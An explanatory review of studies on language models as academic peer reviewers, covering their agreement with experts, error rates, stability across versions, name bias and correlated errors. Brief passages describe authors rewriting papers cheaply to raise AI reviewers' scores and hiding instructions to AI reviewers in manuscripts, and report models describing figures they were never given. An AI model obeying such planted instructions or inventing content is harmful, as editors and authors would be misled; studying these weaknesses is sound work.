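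Each model received the paper as a PDF, with the same guidelines as the experts, and had to write an assessment of about 1,000 words before giving any numbers. It had no web search and only one attempt. The most detailed results are for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 45 papers. The other models were GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They showed similar patterns, though the reasoning models did better than the lightweight ones. Opus 4.6 ran without extended thinking, so its results probably understate what it can do, as Klotzbücher and colleagues acknowledge.

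GPT-5 Pro's ratings of overall quality had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the experts' average, compared with 0.43 between two experts. (A rank correlation is 1 when two raters put the papers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.) This comparison favours the model because an average of two experts is less noisy than one expert's rating. Klotzbücher and colleagues corrected for this and estimated the model's correlation with a single expert at 0.44, almost the same as between two experts. But the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.52 runs from 0.26 to 0.70, so the model could agree with experts noticeably more or less than they agree with each other.

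The result also depends on the statistic. The Pearson correlation, which uses the scores and not just their order, was 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average, compared with 0.57 between two experts. Papers with extreme scores count heavily in this measure, and GPT-5 Pro tended to score those papers closer to the middle. It may therefore be about as good as another expert at ranking papers, but worse at recognising the ones that experts consider exceptionally good or bad.

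### The ceiling on agreement

A correlation of 0.44 looks low, but no rater could get anywhere near 1. The reliability of a referee's score is the share of its variation that comes from the paper's quality and not from the individual referee. A perfect rater would report the quality exactly, without any noise, and its correlation with one referee would be:

correlation of a perfect rater with one referee = √reliability

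The meta-analysis by Bornmann and colleagues found a mean reliability of 0.34 for journal referees. Even a perfect rater would therefore correlate with an individual referee at only 0.58, the square root of 0.34. A second human referee, whose ratings are also noisy, reaches only 0.34. So a model that correlated 0.45 with individual referees would be doing better than a typical referee, although a reader who expected a correlation close to 1 might think it had failed. The average of three referees' ratings is more reliable, at about 0.61, so a perfect rater would correlate with it at 0.78.

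If we treat the agreement of 0.43 between The Unjournal's experts as their reliability, the highest agreement a model could reach with one expert is 0.66. GPT-5 Pro reached 0.44, about two thirds of that.

"Perfect" has a narrow meaning here, because the quality in the formula is whatever the experts agree on, including any prejudice they share. A model could also exceed the ceiling if it had read some of The Unjournal's published evaluations in training, because it could then reproduce an expert's personal opinions as well as the shared ones. Klotzbücher and colleagues can't rule this out, so they propose testing models on papers that The Unjournal evaluates after the models' training has ended.

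### Where the model is too generous

| Criterion | Correlation between two experts | Correlation of GPT-5 Pro with the experts' average | GPT-5 Pro's rating minus the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 | +6.4 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | +4.0 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 | +4.5 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 | +7.9 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | +9.6 |
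| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 | −17.0 |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.13 | 0.43 | +6.1 |

GPT-5 Pro rated papers higher than the experts did on every criterion except open science. The gap was largest for logic and communication, perhaps because working papers by professional economists tend to be fluent. Its ratings for open science may have been low because the model was given only the PDF, so it would have missed data and code that the authors had posted online without mentioning them in the paper. The experts didn't agree with each other about open science at all, which suggests that they understood the criterion differently.

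The correlations in the third column also need correcting for averaging. The same method lowers the correlation for claims and evidence to about 0.33, below the 0.40 between experts. This criterion comes closest to measuring whether a paper's conclusions go beyond its evidence, and it shows the least evidence that the model matches a second expert.

For advancing knowledge, the corrected figure is about 0.36, twice the agreement between experts. This is possible because the ceiling is √0.18, or about 0.42. One explanation is that GPT-5 Pro's scores contained less noise because it applied a single standard to all 45 papers, while each expert rated only a few. With so few papers, chance could also explain much of the difference.

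The model's generous ratings don't mean that language models are lenient in general. The models in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) recommended major revision or rejection in most of their reviews of published articles. The same sort of model can seem lenient when asked for a percentile but harsh when asked for a recommendation.

Klotzbücher and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 Pro list the most important problems in 14 papers, and compared its lists with the concerns that experts had raised. The model raised nearly all of the experts' main concerns on some papers, but on others it missed important ones and raised problems that no expert had mentioned. These comparisons probably make the model look better than it is, because the researchers also used GPT-5.2 Pro to decide which problems matched, and they counted any match that scored 30% or higher.

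Other studies also suggest that models' ratings are useful but imprecise. Thelwall (2025), in *Responsible Uses of Large Language Models for Research Evaluation*, reports that in most fields models' quality scores for articles correlate more strongly with expert judgement than citation-based indicators do. An earlier draft of the Unjournal study, *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025), describes work by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which models' ratings of 1,220 economics papers broadly followed the rankings of the journals that had published them. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) found that several models could distinguish expert-recommended articles from others but struggled to distinguish levels of recommendation. Those models saw only titles and abstracts, which may not contain enough information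 for the finer distinctions.

### Claude against 134 paid reviews

Two reports can lead to the same score but differ greatly in how much they help the author, so King and Worthington compared the reports themselves. They used rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on a draft before its author sends it to a journal. Their sample contains all 124 eligible papers submitted from 2019 to 2026 and 134 human reviews, since ten papers had two.

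They chose rapidPeer because its reviews are unusually good. Specialists in the field pick the reviewers, who must read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive comments. When rapidPeer surveyed authors a week after delivery, 88% of the 74 who answered rated their review high or very high quality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was therefore compared with reviewers who had more time and better incentives than most journal referees.

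Claude reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it got the anonymised manuscript and the instructions that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers, and had no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it got a longer prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. King and Worthington wrote the tuned prompt before any judging and did not adjust it afterwards.

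The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, ranked the two reviews of each paper overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, weaknesses and sources, and scored each review from 0 to 10. It saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. This rule matters because language models sometimes favour whichever text comes first.

Claude's tuned reviews won all 132 of the pairs with a consistent winner. In the other two, the preference changed with the order of the reviews. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out that one figure in the paper appears to show 134 wins out of 134, with no explanation of the difference. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), Claude won every comparison on methods, weaknesses and sources, 99% on figures and tables, and 92% each on theory,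 framing and communication. Its average score was 8.7, against 6.0 for the human reviews.

The gap was largest for sources (9.55 against 4.73) and for figures and tables (7.57 against 2.95). Many of the human reviewers wrote nothing about the figures. Much of the lead on sources came from web search, since Claude won only 62% of those comparisons without it. A human reviewer with an extra hour could also have searched for missing literature, so part of this result reflects effort rather than judgement, though that may not matter to an author who just wants to find missing citations.

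King and Worthington tested other explanations for Claude's wins. When they kept only the 44 pairs with reviews of similar length, Claude won all 44. When they had Claude rewrite the human reviews in its own style without changing the arguments, the human reviews still won none, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87. Claude might have seen published versions of the older papers in training, but without web search its reviews scored about the same on papers from 2022 or earlier (8.2) as on those from 2025 and 2026 (8.1). These checks make it unlikely that Claude won only by writing longer or smoother reviews, or by remembering the papers.

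### Three former editors

King and Worthington also asked three former editors of leading journals to judge ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews each. The editors picked the AI review in 26 of the 30 judgements. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that they didn't know one review in each pair came from a model, so they can't have favoured or penalised it for that reason.

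GPT-5.5 agreed with the editors 87% of the time mostly because it nearly always chose the AI review, as the editors did in 26 of their 30 choices. A judge that always picked the AI review without reading either one would have agreed with them just as often. This largely explains why the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often than with each other (80%), which 新智元 finds notable.

A bigger problem is that the editors had not read the manuscripts, whereas in ordinary editorial work they would at least have the paper to hand. They could tell which review was clearer, more specific and more thorough, but not whether a review's main objection was right. Li (2026) argues in *Is AI review better than human review?* that someone who hasn't studied a paper can't assess the scientific depth of a review of it.

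In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) repeats further criticisms from other social scientists: the papers were almost all quantitative, the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects, and a language model drew up the areas for comparison. Erz nevertheless thinks models are excellent at reviewing papers, and uses them before showing drafts to colleagues.

King and Worthington disclose that they helped create and run rapidPeer. This is an unusual conflict of interest because rapidPeer relies on human reviewers, and the study's result isn't good publicity for it.

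### How often the reviews were wrong

A fluent review can misdescribe the paper, and a judge who sees only the reviews may not notice. King and Worthington therefore split the reviews into separate statements about the manuscript and had a model check each one against the text. For this check, they used Claude's matched reviews, the ones without web search.

| | Human reviews | Claude's reviews |
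|---|---|---|
| Checks of statements | 956 | 1,039 |
| Found to be wrong | 152 (15.9%) | 57 (5.5%) |
| Reviews with at least one error | 64.2% | 37.1% |

The human reviews contained errors about three times as often as Claude's. One kind of error was saying that a paper had no robustness checks when it reported them. A model checked the reviews for errors, and people who looked at 90 of its verdicts agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly marked Claude's reviews as mistaken. King and Worthington also added 258 statements whose meaning they had reversed by changing a few words, and the model flagged all of them.

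In the reviews written with web search, all 651 references with a standard identifier existed. Of 100 sampled references that could be assessed, 99 were relevant to the point Claude was making.

This is good evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 reads a manuscript more accurately than a paid expert. But a statement counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. Suppose a reviewer of the remote-work paper writes that the sample size is missing. The paper gives it as 800, so the check would catch the error. If the reviewer instead writes that single questions about satisfaction are worthless, the statement passes because nothing in the manuscript contradicts it, even if survey specialists would reject it. The 5.5% is therefore the rate at which Claude misdescribed papers, and its rate of bad advice could be much higher.

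### Can a language model judge a review?

GPT-5.5's perfect record is a little suspicious. One would expect a few of the 134 reviews by well-paid specialists to contain an insight that outweighs everything in the AI review. Perhaps none did, but the result would have been the same if the judge could not recognise such an insight.

King and Worthington had GPT-5.5 repeat the overall comparison with the full manuscript. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. Its preference therefore wasn't merely due to missing information, but it may still share Claude's idea of what a good review should contain. Li cites Baumann and colleagues, who criticise the use of AI judges on the grounds that AI models think alike. King and Worthington also had the models swap roles,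 but that doesn't solve this problem if Claude and GPT-5.5 have the same preferences.

Scoring by area may add to the problem. For example, one review of the remote-work paper might make a single criticism, that the survey took place only once, but explain why satisfied workers might find it easier to get permission to work from home and name a panel study the authors could use instead. Another might make a weaker version of this point and add comments on the literature, the tables, the theory and the writing. The second review would score higher in most areas, but the first might improve the paper more.

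Researchers could test a judge directly by giving it pairs of reviews where they already know which is better. They would plant a fatal error in a paper and write one short review that explains the error and one long, polished review that misses it. If the judge prefers the long review, its verdicts on other pairs deserve little trust. The style and length checks don't replace this test, because they change how the human review looks but not how important its best point is.

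### What authors think

*Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) covers 44 meta-analyses in economics. The researchers who wrote each one ranked three AI reports on it by how useful they were for improving the paper. A leading model wrote one report in a single pass, and the other two came from more elaborate tools in which several agents debate the paper. Havranek and Irsova had built these tools and expected them to win, but the researchers preferred the single-pass report, even though one of the tools used about thirty times as much text to produce its report.

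Some authors could also recall the referee report from their journal, and they usually ranked it first and never last. In a separate exercise, Havranek and Irsova had three AI judges rank the reports, and the judges almost always put the journal report last.

The AI judges also disagreed with the authors about the AI reports. Gemini's model family had written none of these reports, but Gemini still got the authors' ranking wrong and would have put one of the elaborate tools first. Using a judge from a different company therefore does not guarantee agreement with the authors.

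Both studies found that AI judges preferred AI reports, but their results for human judges conflict. Former editors mostly chose the AI review in one study, while authors mostly chose the journal's report in the other. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

The most important difference is probably that the authors, unlike the editors, knew their papers. An author can tell that an apparently minor comment led to a much better analysis, or that an impressive one asks for data that don't exist. But authors aren't neutral. They had all finished their papers, and may have felt grateful to the referees who helped or remembered mainly the useful reports.

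In Havranek and Irsova's study, the journal referee also had more opportunity to help, because the referee saw an earlier draft with more to fix. The AI tools reviewed the finished paper and could find only the problems that remained. The journal report could therefore have been more useful even if the AI would have done just as well on the earlier draft. In the Harvard study, Claude and the human reviewers worked from the same draft, but nobody asked the authors to compare the two reviews, and the 88% who praised their human review had no AI review to compare it with.

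Li mentions two other studies in which authors judged human and AI reviews. In Lemberger and colleagues' study, authors rated human reviews better on everything except clarity and politeness. In Biswas and colleagues' study, authors at a large AI conference preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones, but named weak judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and verbosity as the AI reviews' main faults. Li concludes that authors generally prefer human reviews, but the second study doesn't fit that conclusion very well.

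| Human judges | Had they read the paper? | What they preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Three former editors (King and Worthington) | No | AI review in 26 of 30 judgements |
| Authors of economics meta-analyses (Havranek and Irsova) | They wrote it | Usually the journal report |
| Authors (Lemberger and colleagues) | They wrote it | Human review, except on clarity and politeness |
| Authors at an AI conference (Biswas and colleagues) | They wrote it | AI review in more categories |

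A better test would give authors both reviews of the same draft, in the same format, without telling them which is which. The researchers would then track what the authors changed and have specialists compare the new version with the old one. King and Worthington did not measure whether their reviews led to better papers. They also told reviewers not to focus on whether a paper was suitable for a journal, so their study concerns advice to authors. Turner thinks the results are impressive for that purpose but leave open who should decide what gets published.

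### Rating one criticism at a time

Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms instead of asking which review was better overall. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For each criticism, a scientist from the relevant subfield decided whether it was correct. If it was, they judged whether it mattered, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

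GPT-5.2 scored highest on a measure that combines all three judgements, with 60.0% compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from that top-rated human, and all three models beat the lowest-rated human on every criterion. The top-rated human is a demanding standard because it is the best of up to three reviewers, chosen after the experts had rated them.

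But the rules helped the models. Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, and they averaged 4.2, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. A referee who reports only the five best points will have a higher share of good ones. If the top-rated human reports were of average length, they would contain about 4.2 criticisms that met the combined standard (48.2% of 8.8), compared with 2.5 for GPT-5.2 (60.0% of 4.2). The models also had to support each point with quotations, which presumably raised their scores for evidence. According to the project's page at CMU, GPT-5.2's review as a whole matched or beat the top-rated human's on 48.6% of the papers, which is close to a tie.

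The models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans did, whereas King and Worthington found Claude wrong much less often than human reviewers. The two results are not directly comparable, because King and Worthington tested newer models and defined an error differently. Kim and colleagues let scientists reject a criticism that described the manuscript accurately but reflected a misunderstanding of how the field works. They attribute most of the incorrect criticisms to three weaknesses: limited knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of material across long papers with supplementary files, and treating small issues as serious ones.

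About a quarter of the models' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. A single AI reviewer found 27% of a human reviewer's points, and another human found 26%. So one AI report seems to add about as much to a human report as a second human report would. A second AI report adds less, because the models' reviews overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviews. None of the reviewed papers were in social science, where disagreements about method may be more fundamental and give the models more conventions to get wrong.

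Two comparisons at medical journals, both cited by King and Worthington, reached opposite results. Rajakumar and colleagues compared reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, whose reviews covered interpretation and originality less. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate anonymised reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, and the editors rated Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviewers on five of seven criteria. The results may be compatible, because Rajakumar's team analysed what the reviews discussed, while Zancanaro's asked editors for their impression of quality. A well-organised review can make a good impression while covering a narrower range of ideas.

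### Predicting which findings replicate

All of these studies measure agreement with somebody's opinion. Replication with new data is a more independent test. If a referee's judgement is useful, the findings it rates as credible should replicate more often than those it rates as doubtful.

Human experts have set a fairly high standard for predicting which findings will replicate. In a prediction market, researchers trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, so the price reflects how likely the traders think that is. Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled four projects that ran these markets, covering 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences. About half of the findings replicated, and the markets predicted the outcome correctly 73% of the time. Surveys of the experts were almost as accurate.

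Before the current language models existed, Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020) trained a model on the text of papers whose replication results they already knew, then tested it on other papers. Its accuracy was between 65% and 78%, about as good as the markets. But the model had learned which word patterns tend to appear in papers that fail to replicate. It couldn't point out flaws, so its accuracy provides little evidence about whether an LLM referee's objections identify the findings that will fail.

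Researchers could test this by asking an LLM referee for the probability that each finding will replicate, then comparing its forecasts with those of experts and prediction markets. They should also compare its forecasts with a simple rule based on the original p-value, since findings with very small p-values replicate more often. This would show whether reading the rest of the paper helps the referee predict better than the p-value alone.

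The replications would have to finish after the model's training ends. Many failed replications in psychology are famous, and a model that remembers them would appear to predict well. The test also needs many studies. With 100 findings, an accuracy of 73% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so a model that got 80% right could easily be no better than the market.

Even an excellent forecaster could be a poor referee, since the remote-work result would probably replicate and still not justify the paper's title.

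## Are their verdicts stable, and can they be swayed?

Current models repeat their own verdicts fairly well when they referee the same paper again. But moving to a newer version of the same model can turn most of its acceptances into rejections. Small changes to the text, or to labels that shouldn't matter, such as the author's name, can also move the score.

### Running the same model again

In October 2026, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland published a study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews, described in a news report by Voss, *56.5% Score Drift* (2026). They had each model review 200 papers from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, ten times each under identical conditions. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for only about a third.

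Voss is too harsh in treating even a one-point change from one week to the next as a basic failure. Requiring ten identical scores is a very strict standard, because a single different score is enough to fail it. If each paper that failed got just two different scores, any two of GPT-6 Sol's runs would have agreed on between 76% and 91% of all the papers. The differences were also small. All ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

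Correlation is a less strict standard. If a model gives five papers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on Monday and 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 on Tuesday, every paper's score changes but the correlation is 1. This model would suit an editor who wants to rank submissions, but an editor who accepts everything above 6 would accept one paper on Monday and two on Tuesday.

Some models are much noisier than others. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), each model reviewed ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of scores for the same paper was about 0.5 rating points for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Averaging four runs would halve these figures, so noise is the easiest of the models' weaknesses to fix.

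Two human referees agree much less often than a model does with itself when re-run, though the fair comparison is with two different models. *DeepInstructor* (2026) reports that only 33.9% of 112,001 pairs of ICLR reviewers gave the same paper the same score, and about a fifth were at least four points apart. Comparing a person with a re-run model would require a referee who had forgotten the paper. The closest test may be an old experiment in which psychology journals rejected eight of nine articles they had already published, although different referees probably read them the second time.

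A stable verdict isn't necessarily right, since a model that gave every paper a 6 would be perfectly consistent. A score can also be stable because it doesn't respond to errors. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes a test on 60 papers in which five numbers in the text contradicted the rest of the paper. For every model, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100.

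### When the model changes

Companies replace their models every few months, and the new version may be far stricter. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review submissions to ICLR 2027 in November 2026, before the conference had made its decisions. The models used the conference's scale from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 count as favouring acceptance. On the main sample of 24 papers, the share they favoured was:

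| Reviewer | Papers rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

A sample of 24 is small, but Guo repeated the comparison between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 on 183 randomly drawn submissions and found a drop of 52 percentage points, with no paper moving up. By contrast, re-running the same version moved between one and five papers in the main sample across the threshold.

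Stating the acceptance rate in the prompt did not help. When Guo asked the models to give a 3 or 4 to roughly the top 30% of submissions, Opus 4.6 favoured 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 still favoured 12%. This is understandable, since a model given one paper at a time can't compare it with the other submissions, and human referees have the same problem.

Opus 5.5 may be stricter than Opus 4.6 partly because it finds more to criticise. Guo removed the scores from both models' reviews, rewrote the criticisms in neutral language and had GPT-6.1 Sol rate them. Opus 5.5's criticisms still led to acceptance 24 percentage points less often. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol judged that the text supported 83% of Opus 5.5's criticisms and 87% of Opus 4.6's, so Opus 5.5 doesn't seem to be inventing most of its extra objections. But a reviewer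 who looks hard enough can find 27 weaknesses in almost any paper, and a longer list doesn't show that the paper is worse than its competitors.

Percentiles were more stable than verdicts. Guo also asked each model to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions, and on 57 papers the estimates from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 correlated at 0.73. Percentiles were also more informative. GPT-6.1 Sol gave nearly every paper a 2, and on papers from the previous year its ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance. Its percentiles put the accepted paper above the rejected one in about 66% of pairs.

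Models from different families disagree more. The four models Hamroun tested recommended major revision or rejection for between 17.5% and 100% of the same published articles. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI reviewers rate 150 ICLR submissions. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 96% of them "weak accept" or better, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rated only 7% that highly. Rank correlations between different models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, so the models also often disagreed about which papers were better.

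Human reviewers agree only weakly with each other, so they don't set a high standard for models to match. Across 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions, Guo found that one human reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. On 99 of the papers, Opus 5.5's percentiles reached 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, while a third human reached 0.23. That difference could be due to chance, but the model at least does not look worse than a person. But no group of human referees becomes 50 points stricter between February and September.

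### Names and universities

*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test in social science of whether irrelevant features sway the models' verdicts. It used four small models that are now several generations old: Meta's LLaMA 3.3, Google's Gemma 3, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

They first checked whether the models could recognise good economics. They collected 1,220 papers: ten recent articles from each of 100 ranked economics journals, 100 articles from unranked open-access journals, and 120 fake papers written by AI. They removed the author and journal names. Each model then acted as a reviewer for a top-five economics journal and rated every paper three times, from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is).

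All four models gave higher average ratings to papers from more prestigious journals, and this held within subfields such as finance. Articles from unranked journals scored about 0.8 to 1.2 points lower than those from the top 25. The differences evidently came from the text, because Gemma's ratings hardly varied with journal rank when it was given only 1% of a paper. However, journal rank is only a rough measure of a paper's quality. The models' ratings were also far too high. LLaMA's average was 5.72 out of 6, which would mean that the top economics journals should publish nearly everything.

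The results for the fake papers cast doubt on what the ratings measure. After adjusting for length, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini rated the fakes about half a point above articles from the top 25 journals. The adjustment is shaky, since the fakes averaged only about 1,400 words and the whole collection about 12,000. But GPT-4o mini was also the best of the four models at recognising fakes when asked directly whether AI had written a paper, and this ability apparently had little effect on its quality ratings.

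The second experiment used 330 of the papers, each in 27 versions. One version was anonymous. Twenty each carried a different author's name: five of the top-ranked male economists, five of the top-ranked female economists, and ten randomly generated names, half male and half female. The other six carried the name of a university. Since nothing else changed, any difference in ratings between versions of the same paper had to come from the name or from chance.

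GPT-4o mini rated a paper 0.39 points higher when it carried a top male economist's name than when it was anonymous. This is more than the difference between its ratings for journals ranked 51 to 75 and for the top 25. Gemma and LLaMA also favoured famous authors, but Claude did not. The three models that favoured famous authors raised their ratings less for top women than for top men. Random male or female names made no difference, so this gap may reflect the fame of the chosen economists more than their gender. All four models rated papers from MIT and Harvard higher than anonymous ones. Gemma marked down papers from universities in Singapore, Thailand and South Africa.

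Human referees also favor prominent authors, perhaps to a greater extent. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment by Huber and colleagues, who invited 3,300 people to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and an unknown junior researcher. The share of referees recommending rejection was 22.6% when they saw only the laureate's name, 48.2% when they saw no name, and 65.4% when they saw only the junior researcher's name. This experiment isn't directly comparable to the one with language models, because it used a single unpublished manuscript and the other used published articles.

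A more recent audit found no such favouritism. In the August 2026 study that also planted errors in conference submissions, Alharbi had two open-weight models score 165 manuscripts presented with no affiliation, a prestigious one, or an invented one that sounded minor. Qwen2.5-VL's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 respectively, and Pixtral-Large's varied just as little.

This is only weak evidence that names don't bias the models, because their scores hardly responded to the quality of the papers either. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. When the models read only the text, they scored every group between 7.0 and 7.2.

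When Alharbi's models described figures they had not been given, they violated an instruction to write "not assessable" if there were no figures. A careless human referee might skip the figures, but would rarely describe ones that weren't in the file. When the models received the figures, the scores Qwen gave rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points in every group, including the clear rejections.

Newer models still react to some labels. Leysen and colleagues changed only the statement in which authors disclose how they used AI. Help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. But when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors reviewing each step, Gemini 4 Argon's rating fell by 0.48 points out of 10. In a simulation with a single AI reviewer, this kind of statement led some reviewers to reject more of the papers they had accepted than an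 ordinary second review would have, by up to 18 percentage points.

The papers were identical, and the models lowered the score without checking any code or data. The penalty may be defensible, since experiments run by an AI agent may deserve extra suspicion, but authors who expect it will play down what the AI did. Leysen and colleagues did not test human referees, who may well react the same way.

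The obvious remedy is to remove names, affiliations and disclosure statements before the model sees the paper, but this works less well for papers the model already knows. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 the titles of papers that ICLR had already decided on, and it named a first author for 27 of them, all correctly. Economists often circulate working papers for years before publication, so a model may have been trained on a version of an anonymous submission that included the names. Human referees can also identify authors by looking up the title.

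### Rewriting a paper to suit the model

Authors can deliberately influence a verdict. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 60 ICLR papers, giving them an AI review of each. Nobody ran new experiments or checked the changes, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 10 across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models.

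The increase in scores after rewriting is about the size of the random variation between two runs of a steady model. That is too small to get a bad paper accepted, but it could easily change the decision on a borderline one. GPT reviewers raised their scores more than Claude did, perhaps because GPT models had done the rewriting.

Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering" and report that most of the changes were stylistic, such as more hedges ("may", "suggests") and more emphatic words ("robust"). Word choice alone may not explain the gain in scores, because in the test by Wang and colleagues, cautious wording lowered scores and bold wording didn't raise them. The rewriting model had also seen a review, so it could answer the reviewer's complaints with a few reassuring sentences. More seriously, some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments did not support.

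The experiment shows that a paper's score can rise when the science stays the same, and an author can keep revising and rescoring it privately until the score rises. A clearer paper may deserve a slightly better score, but the experiment can't test this because no human referees scored the two versions.

*Review Arcade* (2026) gives a lower estimate, finding that superficial edits raised the overall score of 36% of papers. Letting the model invent evidence did not significantly improve scores across the whole collection, although it did for papers the conference had rejected. Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, a practice most conferences forbid.

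Authors have long written with referees in mind, by citing the likely ones or burying a weak result in an appendix. But they usually don't know who the referee will be, and referees may differ in what they like. If a journal uses a publicly available model, authors can test drafts on the same model before submitting and revise them to suit it.

### Why three runs are not three referees

Averaging makes a verdict more reliable only to the extent that the referees make different mistakes. If n equally accurate referees have errors that correlate with each other, their average is as accurate as that of a smaller number of independent referees:

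equivalent independent referees = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation between errors)

Three referees whose errors are uncorrelated count as three. In Guo's tests, percentiles from two runs of the same version of Opus correlated at 0.87 or 0.94, so an error correlation of 0.9 is plausible for repeated runs. Three runs would then be worth 1.07 referees. Repeating the run removes some noise, but if one run misses that a question about working life fails to measure wellbeing, the other two probably will too. Litvak's repeated runs on the psychology papers found no new errors.

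Using different models helps, but the benefit is limited. With a correlation of 0.3 between models, eight models are equivalent to 2.6 independent referees, and a hundred are equivalent to only 3.3.

Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, reports a similar result. Eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Each model agreed with human reviewers about as well as the humans agreed with one another. But the eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. Even their pooled reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised. Mueller tested six remedies, including a more varied set of models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None of them both restored independent judgement and improved the scores.

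Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that when the models discussed the papers and read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones. Nine models then acted as area chair. All nine contradicted the conference's real decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews.

But the conference had based its decisions on those same human reviews, so reading them made the decisions easier to predict. The AI reviews also got no credit for valid weaknesses that no human reviewer had mentioned. The study shows that the models share a view of papers that differs from the view humans hold, but it can't show which view is right.

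Baumann and colleagues similarly found that AI scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). The AI reviews were also repetitive in their wording. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Garg, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose at random among the wrong ones, that rate would be 33%. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

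A second model is more useful to an editor for finding specific errors than for a second opinion on whether to publish. Zubeldia and colleagues compared which planted errors each system found in the astrophysics papers. Systems with similar detection rates often found noticeably different errors, and agreement between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54.

### The same model at every journal

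Inconsistent human refereeing helps authors in one way, because a good paper rejected by one journal may be accepted by the next. If each journal has an independent 50% chance of wrongly rejecting the paper, the chance that three in a row reject it is 12.5%. If all three instead rely on one model that has the same error rate but always gives the paper the same verdict, the chance is 50%. A model that consistently underrates an unusual method could keep it out of a whole field.

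Shared blind spots also let bad papers through. When one referee misses a flaw, another on the same panel or at the next journal may catch it. But if every journal uses a model that accepts single-question measures of wellbeing, nobody will object to the remote-work paper's measure.

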